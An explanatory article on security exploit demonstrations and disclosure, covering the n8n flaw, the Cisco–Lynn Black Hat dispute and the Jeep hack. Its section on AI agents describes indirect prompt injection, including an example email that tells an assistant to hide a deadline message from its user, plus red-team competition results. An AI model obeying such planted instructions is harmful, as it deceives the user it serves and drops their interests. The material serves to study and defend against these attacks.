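# Public exploit demonstrations and the security of AI agents

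## What an exploit demonstration is and what its publication can change

A public exploit demonstration is a talk, video, article or code release that shows a working way to break into a product. Security researchers have given such demonstrations for decades, on products ranging from network equipment to cars. Since 2025, many have involved AI agents, which are programs that read email, browse the web or write software on a person's behalf. When a demonstration is published, the vendor (the company or project that makes the product) and the product's users learn that something needs fixing, but attackers may also learn how to do what the researcher did. Arguments over whether and how to publish are largely about whether the vendor and users will act before attackers do, and with what result.

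### One flaw, from discovery to the last installed fix

A recent flaw in n8n, an open-source program that links apps and services into automatic workflows, illustrates the process. Many people use n8n to build AI agents. According to TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* (2026), researchers at the security company Cyera discovered in early November 2025 that an attacker without an account could take control of some n8n servers over the internet.

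Cyera had found a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a product that lets someone do what its owner did not authorise. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated reports of such flaws since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, lists programming errors, design decisions, wrong settings and unexpected interactions between systems as possible causes. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an exploit that someone makes to show that the vulnerability is real, whether or not they release the code.

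n8n learned of the problem that same month and released a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, on 18 November. The time a vendor takes to release a fix after learning of a vulnerability is its patch speed, and n8n's was under three weeks. The company then said nothing in public about the flaw for fifty days. In n8n's *Security Advisory* it gave its reasons: it wanted customers to have the chance to update in their own time, and it feared widespread attacks if the news came out before a remedy was in place.

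Details of the vulnerability became public on 7 January 2026. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) lists three publications that day: the official advisory, Cyera's technical account, and a proof of concept with working code from Valentin Lobstein, a researcher outside n8n and Cyera. Cyera followed coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Full disclosure means publishing a vulnerability's details without waiting for a fix.

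The flaw now also had a public identifier, CVE-2026-21858. CVE is the common public list of vulnerabilities, and it gives each one an identifier so that, as the CVE Program's *Terminology* explains, different parties can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Many organisations find their vulnerable machines with scanning software, which relies on public databases that rely on CVE entries. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* warns that everyone along this chain can miss a fix that has no entry. Rapid7, which sells scanning software, expected to have its check for the n8n flaw ready on 9 January, two days after Lobstein's code came out.

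Remediation is the installation of a fix on the systems that need it, and for n8n it was faster for some users than for others. The company upgraded the copies that it runs for its cloud customers. People who ran n8n on their own servers had to install the fix themselves, and on 11 January the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that monitors the internet for security problems, still counted 59,559 vulnerable systems. Censys, a company that also scans the internet, observed 26,512 exposed hosts, while Schneier (2026), in *New Vulnerability in n8n*, quoted an estimate of 100,000 affected servers from the people who found the flaw. None of the three figures is a reliable count of the servers that an attacker could have entered. Censys, for example, searched by version number, but an old version was open to this attack only if its owner had set up certain kinds of web form, and n8n had to widen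 its description of those forms after the first announcement.

Owners delay patching for practical reasons as well as from neglect. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes how an organisation obtains a patch, tests it, installs it, often restarts the system and then checks that the change has taken effect. The organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage or a regulator's certification. Some products are so old that the vendor will never issue a patch. A vulnerability lasts until the last affected system has received the fix or gone out of use, and usually nobody records that date.

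Attacks can begin at any point in this process. A vulnerability is exploited in the wild when someone uses it against systems without the owners' consent, and it is a zero-day if that happens before public disclosure or before a fix exists. Some writers use only one of these conditions. Attacker uptake is the use of a published exploit or technique in real attacks. When the n8n flaw became public, Censys knew of no confirmed large-scale exploitation but thought it likely to follow soon. CSA Singapore's government advisory *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* told users to update immediately and noted reports of a public proof of concept.

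### AI agents and indirect prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. A typical example is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that became popular in early 2026. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes it as having a list of "skills", each a tool with its documentation. When a user gives the agent a goal, it chooses the steps itself, picking skills by their descriptions and running them.

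Agents have ordinary software bugs, such as the n8n flaw, but they also have a weakness that conventional programs lack. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes a temporary implementation bug in OpenClaw, which had its own CVE number, from the danger that comes with an agent's power to act as its user. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits that power by planting instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, document or email, and the agent follows them against its user's interest. The attack is possible, and hard for vendors to fix, because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved content as the same kind of text, with no reliable barrier between instructions and other content.

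*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an office inbox. A user asks an assistant to look for urgent messages. One of the emails looks like marketing, but it asks the assistant to mark the message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user receives a tidy summary and misses the deadline. The attacker only has to send an email, without needing a password or running a program on the user's computer.

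The example comes from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times and worked on every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Participants could see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker normally would, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks of this kind.

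Older definitions of an exploit fit prompt injection only loosely, because CERT/CC describes an exploit as software and a prompt injection is text. It is also less clear which vendor could fix the problem. CERT/CC faced this difficulty when it published a note on a weakness shared by all machine-learning classifiers trained with one very common method. The method's inventors had not deployed any such classifiers, and there was no list of the companies that had.

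### How much a demonstration gives away

Demonstrations differ greatly in how much they reveal. The grades below run from least to most.

| What the publisher releases | What the public learns | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a flaw exists | Some product, or some version of it, is unsafe | Find the flaw and build an exploit |
| The kind of flaw | The type of weakness and roughly where it lies | Find the exact fault and build an exploit |
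| A video of the result | An exploit exists, and what it achieves | Much the same, with better reason to try |
| A full account | The cause of the flaw and how the exploit uses it | Turn the account into something that works |
| Working code | The exploit itself | Adapt it to a target |
| A packaged tool | A program that needs no understanding of the flaw | Choose a target |

A video of an exploit's result can be striking yet reveal little about how the exploit works, as with the Jeep that two researchers took over remotely in 2015. By contrast, CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defines full disclosure as including the release of all information, even the proof of concept. CERT/CC notes that in coordinated disclosure the parties typically withhold the proof of concept to slow down anyone trying to build an exploit. The n8n case shows the limit of this restraint, since Cyera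 could control only its own publications, not Lobstein's. But a notice with too little detail can fail to get administrators to act.

For prompt injection, the upper grades of the table merge, because the exploit consists of words and a full account that quotes it also releases it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore gave different audiences different amounts of material. They published the test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models, and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States received the whole set. Most of the successful attack texts were not published.

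### How publication can help and how it can harm

Publication can pressure a vendor to fix a flaw sooner. If only the vendor knows about the flaw, it can delay the repair with little harm to its reputation. Delay becomes riskier once customers know too, or once a date is set for telling them. CERT/CC observes that a catchy name, such as "Ni8mare" for the n8n flaw, doesn't make a vulnerability more dangerous technically, but the attention can force a vendor to prioritize it. Repairs to less publicized flaws may then have to wait.

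Users benefit from the warning even after the vendor has released a fix. Installing patches takes effort, and CERT/CC considers knowledge of a vulnerability often the main reason people install them. It advises vendors against silent fixes, which repair a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes, because far fewer people install them. For people running their own n8n servers, the fix was much like a silent one during the fifty days before 7 January. A warning also lets people protect themselves in other ways, such as turning off the exposed feature or an agent's access to email.

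Publication can also help people who have never used the product. Other builders can check their own designs for the same weakness, and researchers can study its causes.

One harm of publication is that it makes attacks easier. An attacker who has working code can skip the search for the flaw and most of the engineering, so less skilled people can carry out the attack.

Publishing a demonstration can also make attacks come earlier. Souppaya and Scarfone state as a general rule that risk usually rises once a vulnerability is public, because attackers become more likely to develop exploits for it. A flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use, became public on 3 December 2025. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's computer emergency coordination centre, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers used the flaw within a short time, causing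 simultaneous incidents, including the defacement of a website. It is less clear what prompted the attacks. On 4 December Rapid7 (2025) knew of no genuine public exploit, although several people had already posted code that they presented as one. Blaming a demonstration for attacks like these requires knowing which of the published exploits worked and whether the attacks came after the demonstration.

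Finally, a technique may work on products besides the one demonstrated. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 test scenarios and to several families of models. Participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may have inflated the result. When a technique does carry over, a fix by one vendor leaves the others exposed, and both their engineers and their attackers can learn the technique from the same article.

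### The comparison that nobody can observe

The effect of a publication is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so not every attack or patch that follows a demonstration is an effect of it. The comparison has to specify the alternative. For n8n, the alternative might be permanent silence, an advisory with no technical account, or Cyera's account without Lobstein's code, and each would give a different answer. Measuring how the announcements of 7 January affected remediation would require counts of unpatched servers on the 6th and the 11th, and an estimate of how many there would have been on the 11th if nothing had been announced.

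Attackers can find an unpublished flaw themselves, as CERT/CC points out, but many vulnerabilities may never be used in an attack. Publishing a flaw that attackers would have found anyway may give them little they lack, while publishing one they would never have used could create a new danger. An observer seldom knows in advance which kind a given flaw is. Researchers also tend to publicise serious flaws in popular products, which vendors would hurry to fix and attackers would want to use in any case. A simple comparison of publicised flaws with obscure ones would therefore attribute quick fixes and attacks to publication even when they resulted from the flaw's seriousness or the product's popularity.

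The records are also thin. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered the open evidence on 3,758 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. They found a public disclosure date for 98% of them but a patch date for only 15.7%. They could not calculate patch speed for any of them because they could not find the date on which the vendor first heard of the problem. Most of the exploitation dates were only the dates on which a catalogue had listed the flaw. In a first round of measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually dates on which someone had published an exploit, because one data collector had recorded the two as the same thing. They add that a lack of evidence of exploitation does not establish that there was none.

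The gaps are likely to be wider for AI agents. A successful prompt injection may leave nothing unusual in the reply the user sees, so many victims would have nothing to report. Many publications also appear within a short period. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The second wave of 150 arrived while the project was still merging patches for the first 73. If attacks on OpenClaw rose or fell that spring, any of several hundred publications could have contributed.

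## Cisco, Black Hat and the attempt to stop a talk

In July 2005 the network equipment company Cisco and the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS) tried to stop a talk about taking control of Cisco's routers, the devices that pass data from one network to another. The speaker, ISS researcher Michael Lynn, resigned and gave the talk anyway. The companies sued him the same day and settled the next. Enough time has passed to examine what attackers did with the talk and what Cisco changed because of it.

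### From reverse engineering to an injunction

Lynn told his side to Zetter (2005) in *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb*. On 26 January 2005 Cisco announced a flaw in IOS, the operating system of its routers, that could make a router restart. ISS wanted the details so it could protect its customers, but Cisco would not share them. ISS asked Lynn to find them by reverse engineering, or taking a finished program apart to see how it works. He came across a different, more serious flaw that could let an attacker take control of a router. By his account, Cisco replied that nobody could run an outsider's code on IOS, and his annoyed managers told him to prove Cisco wrong.

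Lynn said that Cisco had found the same flaw about two weeks before he did. Loeb (2005) reported in *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn* that, according to Cisco, IOS releases had contained the fix since April. On 14 June two Cisco employees visited ISS in Atlanta and watched the exploit work. By then ISS had offered the talk to Black Hat, a yearly security conference in Las Vegas. Lynn also said that ISS managers had wanted to give the working exploit to all their sales engineers and testers. He said he resigned on the spot and returned only when they let him decide who could have it.

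Lynn said Cisco became uneasy when it saw the talk listed in the conference programme. It asked him to wait a year, until a new version of IOS was ready. ISS withdrew the talk on Monday 25 July under pressure from Cisco, according to The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute*. Workers sent by Cisco then tore Lynn's slides out of the printed proceedings, with the organisers' permission.

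On Wednesday 27 July Lynn led ISS and the organisers to believe that he would not discuss the flaw. On stage he announced that he had quit his job, then gave the original talk to a cheering audience. He admitted the deception the next day, as eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw* (2005) records.

By Wednesday evening Cisco and ISS had sued Lynn and Black Hat in a federal court in California. Jennifer Granick, who was Lynn's lawyer and calls herself "clearly partisan", sets out the claims in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* (2005). ISS claimed copyright in the slides and said that Lynn had broken his non-disclosure agreement. Cisco claimed copyright in the fragments of its machine code in the slides and said that what Lynn had learned by reverse-engineering IOS was a trade secret.

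Granick found the trade-secret claim the most interesting. California law treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret, but the licence that comes with IOS forbids it. The dispute would have depended on whether breaking the licence made reverse engineering improper. No judge decided this, because the lawyers negotiated through Wednesday night and most of Thursday, and that afternoon the court entered an injunction that both sides had agreed to.

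Lynn and Black Hat promised not to distribute the slides, video or code any further. Lynn also had to surrender his materials and name anyone he had given them to, though he could still study Cisco products by legal means. In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco said it was "gratified with the court's actions", although the judge had not ruled in its favour. Granick explained that the terms mostly required Lynn to do what he was willing to do anyway and that, without a job, he could not pay for a long case.

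The settlement bound only Lynn and Black Hat, and other people already had the slides. ISS's lawyers wrote to Richard Forno, a security researcher who had posted them on his website, and he took them down. *Legal threats continue over Lynn presentation slides* (McMillan and McCarthy, 2005) reports that copies were on several other sites. Forno complained that hardly anyone would have noticed the talk if the companies had kept quiet. A LinuxSecurity report describes half a dozen researchers at DEF CON, the hacker convention that follows Black Hat, working out how to break into two Cisco routers in response to what they saw as censorship.

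### A bug and a technique

Both sides agreed that Lynn had not revealed a new flaw. Cisco used this to play down the talk, while Jeff Moss, the head of Black Hat, defended it by writing in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* (2005) that Lynn had shown how to exploit a known vulnerability remotely. In a more detached summary, *More Cisco/Blackhat* (2005), volunteers who track internet threats for the SANS Internet Storm Center saw nothing fundamentally new in the talk except "a new quality of exploitation".

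A bug is a particular fault that a vendor can remove with an update, whereas a technique is a way of exploiting a whole class of faults, including ones that nobody has found yet. Lynn needed a bug to show anything on stage, and he used the one that Cisco had fixed in April to demonstrate a technique for running an attacker's code on a router.

Many people had doubted that this was possible, because IOS constantly checks its own memory and restarts the router when it finds damage. Attacks that corrupted memory therefore usually caused only a restart, which is a nuisance. But an attacker who can run code on a router can read or redirect the traffic that passes through it. After the talk, administrators had to reconsider every memory-corruption flaw they had dismissed as a nuisance, so the Storm Center told companies to patch.

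Specialists were less surprised, because Felix Lindner, a German researcher known as FX, had been presenting Cisco exploits for years. In slides from a Black Hat conference, FX (2002) called it a common misconception that a crash is the worst that can happen to such a device, then presented an IOS exploit. TaoSecurity's *Mike Lynn Settles*, a blog post by someone who attended FX's follow-up talk in 2003, notes that FX also published an exploit for an older version of IOS and that "nothing bad happened" to him.

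The weakness Lynn had demonstrated did not fit easily into the public list of vulnerabilities. Its entry, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2005-3481*, carries a note that the issue is a general weakness that makes other vulnerabilities easier to exploit, and that perhaps it should be rejected from the list. CERT/CC published a separate note explaining that attackers would typically combine the weakness with another flaw to take over a device.

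Cisco also had to address the bug and the technique separately. The April update fixed the bug, but attackers could still use the technique with other bugs. Cisco (2005) announced versions of IOS with extra memory checks on 2 November, more than three months after the talk. It expected the checks to make such attacks less likely to succeed, but not impossible, and offered no workaround for customers who could not upgrade.

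### Whether customers knew enough

Cisco said it objected to how Lynn disclosed the flaw, not to his having found it. It argued that he had gone outside the industry's established procedures and shown proprietary code that might help someone build an exploit. Cisco and ISS had prepared a replacement talk that covered the flaw without the code. As Granick understood it, Black Hat refused because the slot belonged to Lynn, who could change his subject but not give the slot to Cisco.

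In eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005), Stephen Toulouse of Microsoft cited the affair as an example of why his company asked researchers to withhold details until the vendor could develop and release a patch. That standard allowed Lynn to discuss the bug, which had been fixed three months earlier, but it counts against his revealing the technique. The extra memory checks did not yet exist, and anyone who learned the method could save it for a later flaw. Cisco's case is therefore stronger for the technique than for the bug, although its lawsuit relied on property and contract claims rather than the danger to customers.

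Lynn answered that customers had the fix but no reason to hurry. He said that administrators rarely updated routers unless a fault kept crashing them, and that Cisco had never told them how serious this flaw was. He also opposed waiting a year for the new version of IOS. An attacker would have to take over routers running the existing versions one at a time, but Lynn expected a single exploit to work across routers running the new version, which would make a self-spreading worm possible. Moss wrote that FX agreed. Lynn thought people's habits should change before that version came out.

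Cisco's own documents support part of this. On the day of the talk, the company insisted that Lynn had disclosed no new vulnerability, but in its advisory of 29 July, Cisco (2005) said that the vulnerability had been disclosed at the talk. Cisco had fixed the bug in an April update but said almost nothing about it to customers. One customer, a security analyst at Honeywell, was furious that Cisco had not told owners of unpatched routers. The advisory also shows that the immediate danger was limited. An attack worked only on routers set up for IPv6, a newer version of the internet's basic protocol that was not yet in general use, and only from the same local network, so a stranger could not have used the bug from across the internet.

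Lynn also considered the matter urgent because someone had stolen IOS source code and posted it online, and because Chinese websites were discussing Cisco flaws. A contributor to a network operators' mailing list (NANOG, 2005) corrected the rumour that Lynn had found a working technique on those sites, saying he had found only evidence that people were trying to develop one.

How much the talk revealed is less clear. Granick wrote that it contained no exploit code and too little detail to build an exploit easily, and that other researchers who saw it thought building one would still take a lot of work. She also wrote that Cisco's own staff had failed to build one from the same information, but her source for this was Lynn.

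Nobody sued FX, who had released more than Lynn. TaoSecurity suggested two possible reasons: Lynn was an American working for a security company that was cooperating with the vendor, or Cisco considered FX's targets too old to matter. The claims in the lawsuit fit the first explanation better. Because ISS had employed Lynn, it could assert rights over his slides and hold him to a non-disclosure agreement, but it had no such claims against FX. The companies could therefore act against Lynn whether or not his material was more dangerous than what was already public.

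### "Information anarchy" and its critics

The quarrel continued an older argument over full disclosure. The best-known attack on the practice is *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) by Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre. Culp blamed researchers for their part in a year of destructive worms, including Code Red and Nimda. He defined information anarchy as deliberately publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting vulnerabilities, regardless of how people might use them.

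Culp's evidence was that every one of these worms used a flaw for which such instructions were widely available. The worms used the published techniques, and in some cases the same code and even file names. He also disputed the claimed benefits of publishing the instructions. He argued that administrators need to know which patch to install, not how the attack works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He said publicity had not made people patch either, since some of the fixes had been available for up to a year before the worms struck. He also warned that vendors would stop being open about flaws if openness always led to attacks.

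The copied file names are good evidence that the worm writers used published research, but they do not show how many worms there would have been without that research. Culp accepted that some people could write worms without help, but he wanted to stop novices from doing it. He took users' failure to install patches as a sign that exploit details do not move them to act, while Lynn saw the same neglect among router owners and concluded that they needed a demonstration.

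Culp wanted researchers to publish which products were affected, what damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves, but not the method of attack. Lynn's talk went further and explained part of the method. Cisco didn't meet Culp's standard either, because by Lynn's account it had left out the damage an attacker could do.

Richard Clarke, then the White House's adviser on computer security, took a similar position at Black Hat in 2002. InternetNews' *Government Against Full Disclosure of Vulnerabilities* reports that he wanted researchers to tell the vendor first, then the government if the vendor did nothing, and everyone else only once a patch was out. Lynn's disclosure would also have met these conditions.

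In the best-known reply to Culp, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier (2001, *Crypto-Gram*) accused Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict information about vulnerabilities. Four years later, in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*, he applied his view to Lynn's case, arguing that a company able to suppress news of its flaws has no incentive to improve its security, and that its customers cannot make informed choices about what to buy. He favoured giving vendors a head start because publication helps criminals too, but he opposed enforcing this by lawsuit. No law could reach researchers in every country, so vendors had to plan for some flaws becoming public without warning. Under the same post, he conceded that Lynn might have acted irresponsibly at first, but he thought Lynn had been right to speak once Cisco tried to silence him.

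Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told eWeek that criminals ignore bans on reverse engineering, so a ban restrains only the people who would report what they find. The researcher known as Weld Pond, who supported disclosure, thought in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* that it brought flaws more attention, because the finder wants press coverage and the vendor usually does not. But he observed that most users still did not realise they needed to patch.

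### What attackers and Cisco did afterwards

No known attack used Lynn's technique. Cisco said in its November advisory that it was not aware of any malicious use. Naraine (2005), in *Cisco Patches Black Hat IOS Flaw*, reported that the exploit code from the talk was publicly available. But Cisco had written only that such code existed, and according to a statement on the operators' list, nobody outside Cisco and ISS had received it. Later in November, UPI's *Hackers penetrate network routers* (2005) quoted experts who saw attackers probing routers, but it did not link the probing to Lynn.

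The longer record is similar. In *Cisco IOS Router Exploitation*, Lindner (2009) wrote that attackers did not appear to be using this class of flaw in the wild. In the slides for the same talk, *Router Exploitation*, Lindner (2009) attributed the publicised break-ins to bad settings, insiders and easily exploited flaws. He doubted that many successful attacks had gone unnoticed, because the routers were so fragile. In 2015 Cisco reviewed several cases since 2011 of malicious software on IOS routers. It found no sign that the intruders had exploited a vulnerability to install the software, and the evidence pointed to stolen administrator passwords or physical access.

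A technical obstacle is a likelier explanation for this than the injunction, since the slides had spread anyway. IOS came in so many builds that almost every router arranged its memory differently. djtechnocrat (2008) explains in *25C3*, a blog post relaying a Heise Security report, that the Cisco exploits published until then worked only on the system they had been built for. FX presented a reliable method in December 2008, more than three years after Lynn's talk. Lynn had proved that an attacker could take control of a router, but doing so would still have taken a lot of work, and using a stolen password was easier.

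The evidence of change at Cisco is more direct, because the company attributed its November memory checks to research that followed from the Black Hat demonstration. The public talk may not have been necessary, since Cisco's engineers had seen the exploit in private on 14 June and the company might have added the checks without the talk. The talk's effect on what customers learned is clearer. Cisco said on 28 July that it would issue an advisory to clear up confusion caused by Lynn's disclosure, and it did so the next day.

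Evidence that customers acted on the warning is weak. Moss claimed in November that thousands of routers had been patched since the talk and would not have been patched without it. He gave no source for the number, and Cisco and ISS had sued the conference he ran. Cisco had also begun removing old versions of IOS from its download site in April and May, so some of the upgrades may have been unrelated to the talk.

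Cisco may have lost some goodwill by suing. Marc Maiffret of the security company eEye told The Register that more people would now look for flaws in Cisco's routers and fewer would want to report them to Cisco. It is unknown whether reports later fell.

### Access cards and subway tickets

Companies and public bodies kept trying to stop talks. In February 2007 the security company IOActive planned to show at a Black Hat conference in Washington how to copy the cards that open many office doors. HID Global, which makes such cards, warned IOActive that the talk might infringe its patents. IOActive dropped the demonstration because it decided it could not afford a lawsuit, and no court considered whether the patents applied.

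Boston's transit authority went to court in August 2008 to stop three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from describing weaknesses in its fare cards at DEF CON. A judge temporarily barred the talk the day before it was scheduled, and the students did not give it. By then the conference had handed out their slides, and the authority had put a report by the students into the public court file. Ten days later another judge declined to extend the order. He thought the federal computer crime law the authority relied on probably did not cover a talk to an audience.

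## Remote car hacking and the Jeep recall

In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, days after a magazine described how two researchers had taken control of a moving Jeep from miles away. The researchers had privately told the company about their work months earlier, and the company had released an update before the article appeared. This sequence helps separate the effect of the private notice from that of the publicity.

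### From a cable to the mobile network

Charlie Miller was a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek worked for IOActive, the company that had canceled its access-card demonstration in 2007. In 2013, after about ten months of work, they took control of a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape using equipment connected inside the car. They could make the Prius brake at 80 miles per hour and disable the Escape's brakes at low speed. Dark Reading's *Car Hackers Release Tools* reports that they published a paper and their software, hoping that other researchers would look for more weaknesses.

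Neither Ford nor Toyota promised a fix. Ford called the attack "highly aggressive direct physical manipulation of one vehicle" and saw no risk to customers, while Toyota said it concentrated on remote attacks. According to IT World Canada, representatives of both companies argued that the demonstration was not a hack because it needed a wired connection. Miller later said in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* that the manufacturers "blew us off" because the attack required physical access, so he and Valasek decided to show that they could do the same remotely.

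According to CERT/CC, a 2011 paper by researchers at two American universities had already included successful experiments in controlling a car's physical functions remotely. But the researchers had not named the manufacturer, which put less pressure on the industry, according to *Staged Hacking Shows Vulnerability of Connected Vehicles* (2015), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Ford and Toyota could still treat remote attacks as a problem for other companies or for the future.

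Miller and Valasek publicly identified the next car they hacked, Miller's own 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Its entertainment system, Uconnect, was connected to Sprint's mobile network. Uconnect's makers had left open, by mistake, an access point that accepted commands without checking who sent them. From there, with much more work, the two men reached the internal network that controls the engine, brakes and steering.

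FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary, gave the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a chronology of the company's response. In *Remote Car Hacking*, Miller and Valasek (2015) listed the notices they had sent. The table combines the two accounts.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside company's security test reveals the open access point to Fiat Chrysler |
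| July 2014 | The first fixes go into new cars of the 2015 model year |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek tell Fiat Chrysler of an exposed service in the entertainment system |
| March 2015 | They report that they can send commands to the car's internal network, and say they will present the work in August |
| May 2015 | They report that the attack works over the mobile network as well as Wi-Fi |
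| 16 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler releases an update for cars already sold |
| 21 July 2015 | *Wired* magazine publishes its article, and NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 22–23 July 2015 | Sprint tests a block on its network in one market, then extends it nationwide |
| 24 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler announces the recall |
| Early August 2015 | Miller and Valasek give their talk at Black Hat and publish the paper |

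### What private notice achieved and what publicity added

Miller and Valasek did not prompt Fiat Chrysler's first repairs. When they first wrote to the company, it had known about the open access point for nine months, and its supplier was already fixing new cars. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models did not get an update until 16 July 2015, eighteen months after the security test. The researchers may have influenced that date, because the company had known since March that they would speak in August, and it released the update about three weeks before the talk.

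Fiat Chrysler (FCA US) said in *Unhacking the hack* (2015) that it had begun distributing the software before anyone demonstrated a compromise. That is true of the public demonstration, but Miller and Valasek had told the company in March that they could send commands to the car's internal network.

Owners had to act to get the update. According to FCA US's *Unhacking the hacked Jeep® SUV* (2015), they could download it to a USB drive and install it in 30 to 45 minutes with the car parked, or ask a dealer to do it for free. The company had given them little reason to hurry. *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015) reported that its notice had not explained that hackers could control a Jeep wirelessly. Andy Greenberg, the *Wired* reporter who had been driving the hacked Jeep, told PBS News Hour that the company had released the patch "very quietly".

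The recall came within three days of the article. NHTSA had learned of the planned update in a call with Fiat Chrysler on 15 July and had heard further technical details on the 17th. Miller and Valasek had also sent NHTSA an advance copy of their paper that month. Yet the agency asked for a recall only on the 21st, the day the article appeared. Officials may have needed a few days to study the information, but the timing suggests that publicity affected the decision.

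Fiat Chrysler agreed to the recall but denied that the vulnerability was a legal defect. It said a recall would "maximize awareness" of the update and speed up its spread, an implicit admission that the first announcement had not reached everyone. The recall also covered more cars than the company's list of 22 July, which consisted mostly of 2013 and 2014 models. Two days later, the company had added most of the 2015 versions, along with the Chrysler 300, Dodge Charger and Dodge Challenger.

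The company began notifying owners in late August and mailed them USB drives with the update already loaded. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 537,305 vehicles, or 38% of the total, as remedied by the October 2015 report. The share rose to 68% in January 2016 and nearly 99% in July 2017. These figures include some cars that dealers inspected and found did not need the update. The company would not tell Levin how many owners had received the software before the recall, so the number of updates the recall added cannot be calculated.

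Sprint's block protected people much faster than the recall. It closed the long-distance route into the cars by 23 July, or the 24th by Miller and Valasek's account, and owners did not have to do anything. According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the remaining risk was limited to attacks from within about 30 metres on the roughly 3% of owners who paid for a Wi-Fi hotspot. The block also worked without a complete list of affected models, which the recall needed. In August, Fiat Chrysler had to recall another 7,810 cars, all Jeep Renegades.

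Publicity's role in the block is harder to judge. On 22 July, Fiat Chrysler said that it had been working with suppliers on ways to block remote access, but not for how long. It had known since May that the attack worked over the mobile network, yet Sprint needed only a day to extend the block across the country after testing it in one market. The article probably brought the block forward, even if it did not cause it.

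### The highway and the planned release

Greenberg had agreed to be the target but did not know what would happen. He was driving on a highway near St Louis when Miller and Valasek turned up the music, switched on the wipers and then cut the transmission. The Jeep lost speed in traffic, on a stretch with no shoulder, and a truck had to pass it.

Many readers were angry. Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, quotes the website Fusion calling the demonstration "a really, really dumb stunt" and mentions a viewer who apparently called the police. The security researcher Robert Graham replied that the risk had been small and the benefits very large. Miller said they had been as safe as they could be, but Hackett thought an empty car park or a test track would obviously have been safer. He also worried that the row would distract people from how badly carmakers protected their vehicles. Greenberg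 conceded to PBS News Hour that the highway was perhaps not the smartest choice, and said nobody had known about the missing shoulder. He still thought it important to show how frightening such an attack could be.

The other drivers on the highway had not agreed to take part. A demonstration on a test track would have proved the same flaw, and both Fiat Chrysler and NHTSA already had the details, so using a highway could only add drama. That drama may have helped bring about the recall, but nobody can know whether a film from a test track would have done as well.

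Fiat Chrysler objected to the release of code, saying it did not condone publishing "how-to information" that might help hackers get into vehicles, according to Naked Security's *How to hack a Jeep Cherokee*. Miller and Valasek thought the release would help carmakers learn to block intrusions. They planned to publish code for getting into the entertainment system, but this code would not work on updated cars. Greenberg said they would release only some of their code, too little for others to easily repeat the whole attack. The researchers told Reuters that the harder step, getting from the entertainment system to the network that controls the car, would take other top hackers months to reproduce.

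What the researchers planned to publish could still do harm. Greenberg thought that people could use it to interfere with the dashboard functions of cars that hadn't been updated, and the researchers said that modest changes would make their code work on other types of vehicle. But an attacker would have had trouble targeting a particular person's car, and Valasek said, "You have to attack random cars."

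When Fiat Chrysler objected, most of the cars probably lacked the update, and the code might have worked on them. By the time of the talk, Sprint's block was in place. Dark Reading's *Jeep Hack 0Day* quotes Valasek telling reporters that the attack could no longer be used, and the full paper was due the following Monday. Miller and Valasek had shown the result in the article but waited until the talk two weeks later to explain the method, which gave time for most of the danger from explaining it to pass.

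The talk drew more people than the room could hold, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015). Valasek asked companies to stop calling their products unhackable. eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears* quotes a tweet from Miller: "I wonder what is cheaper, designing secure cars or doing recalls?"

### No known attacks, and less research than hoped

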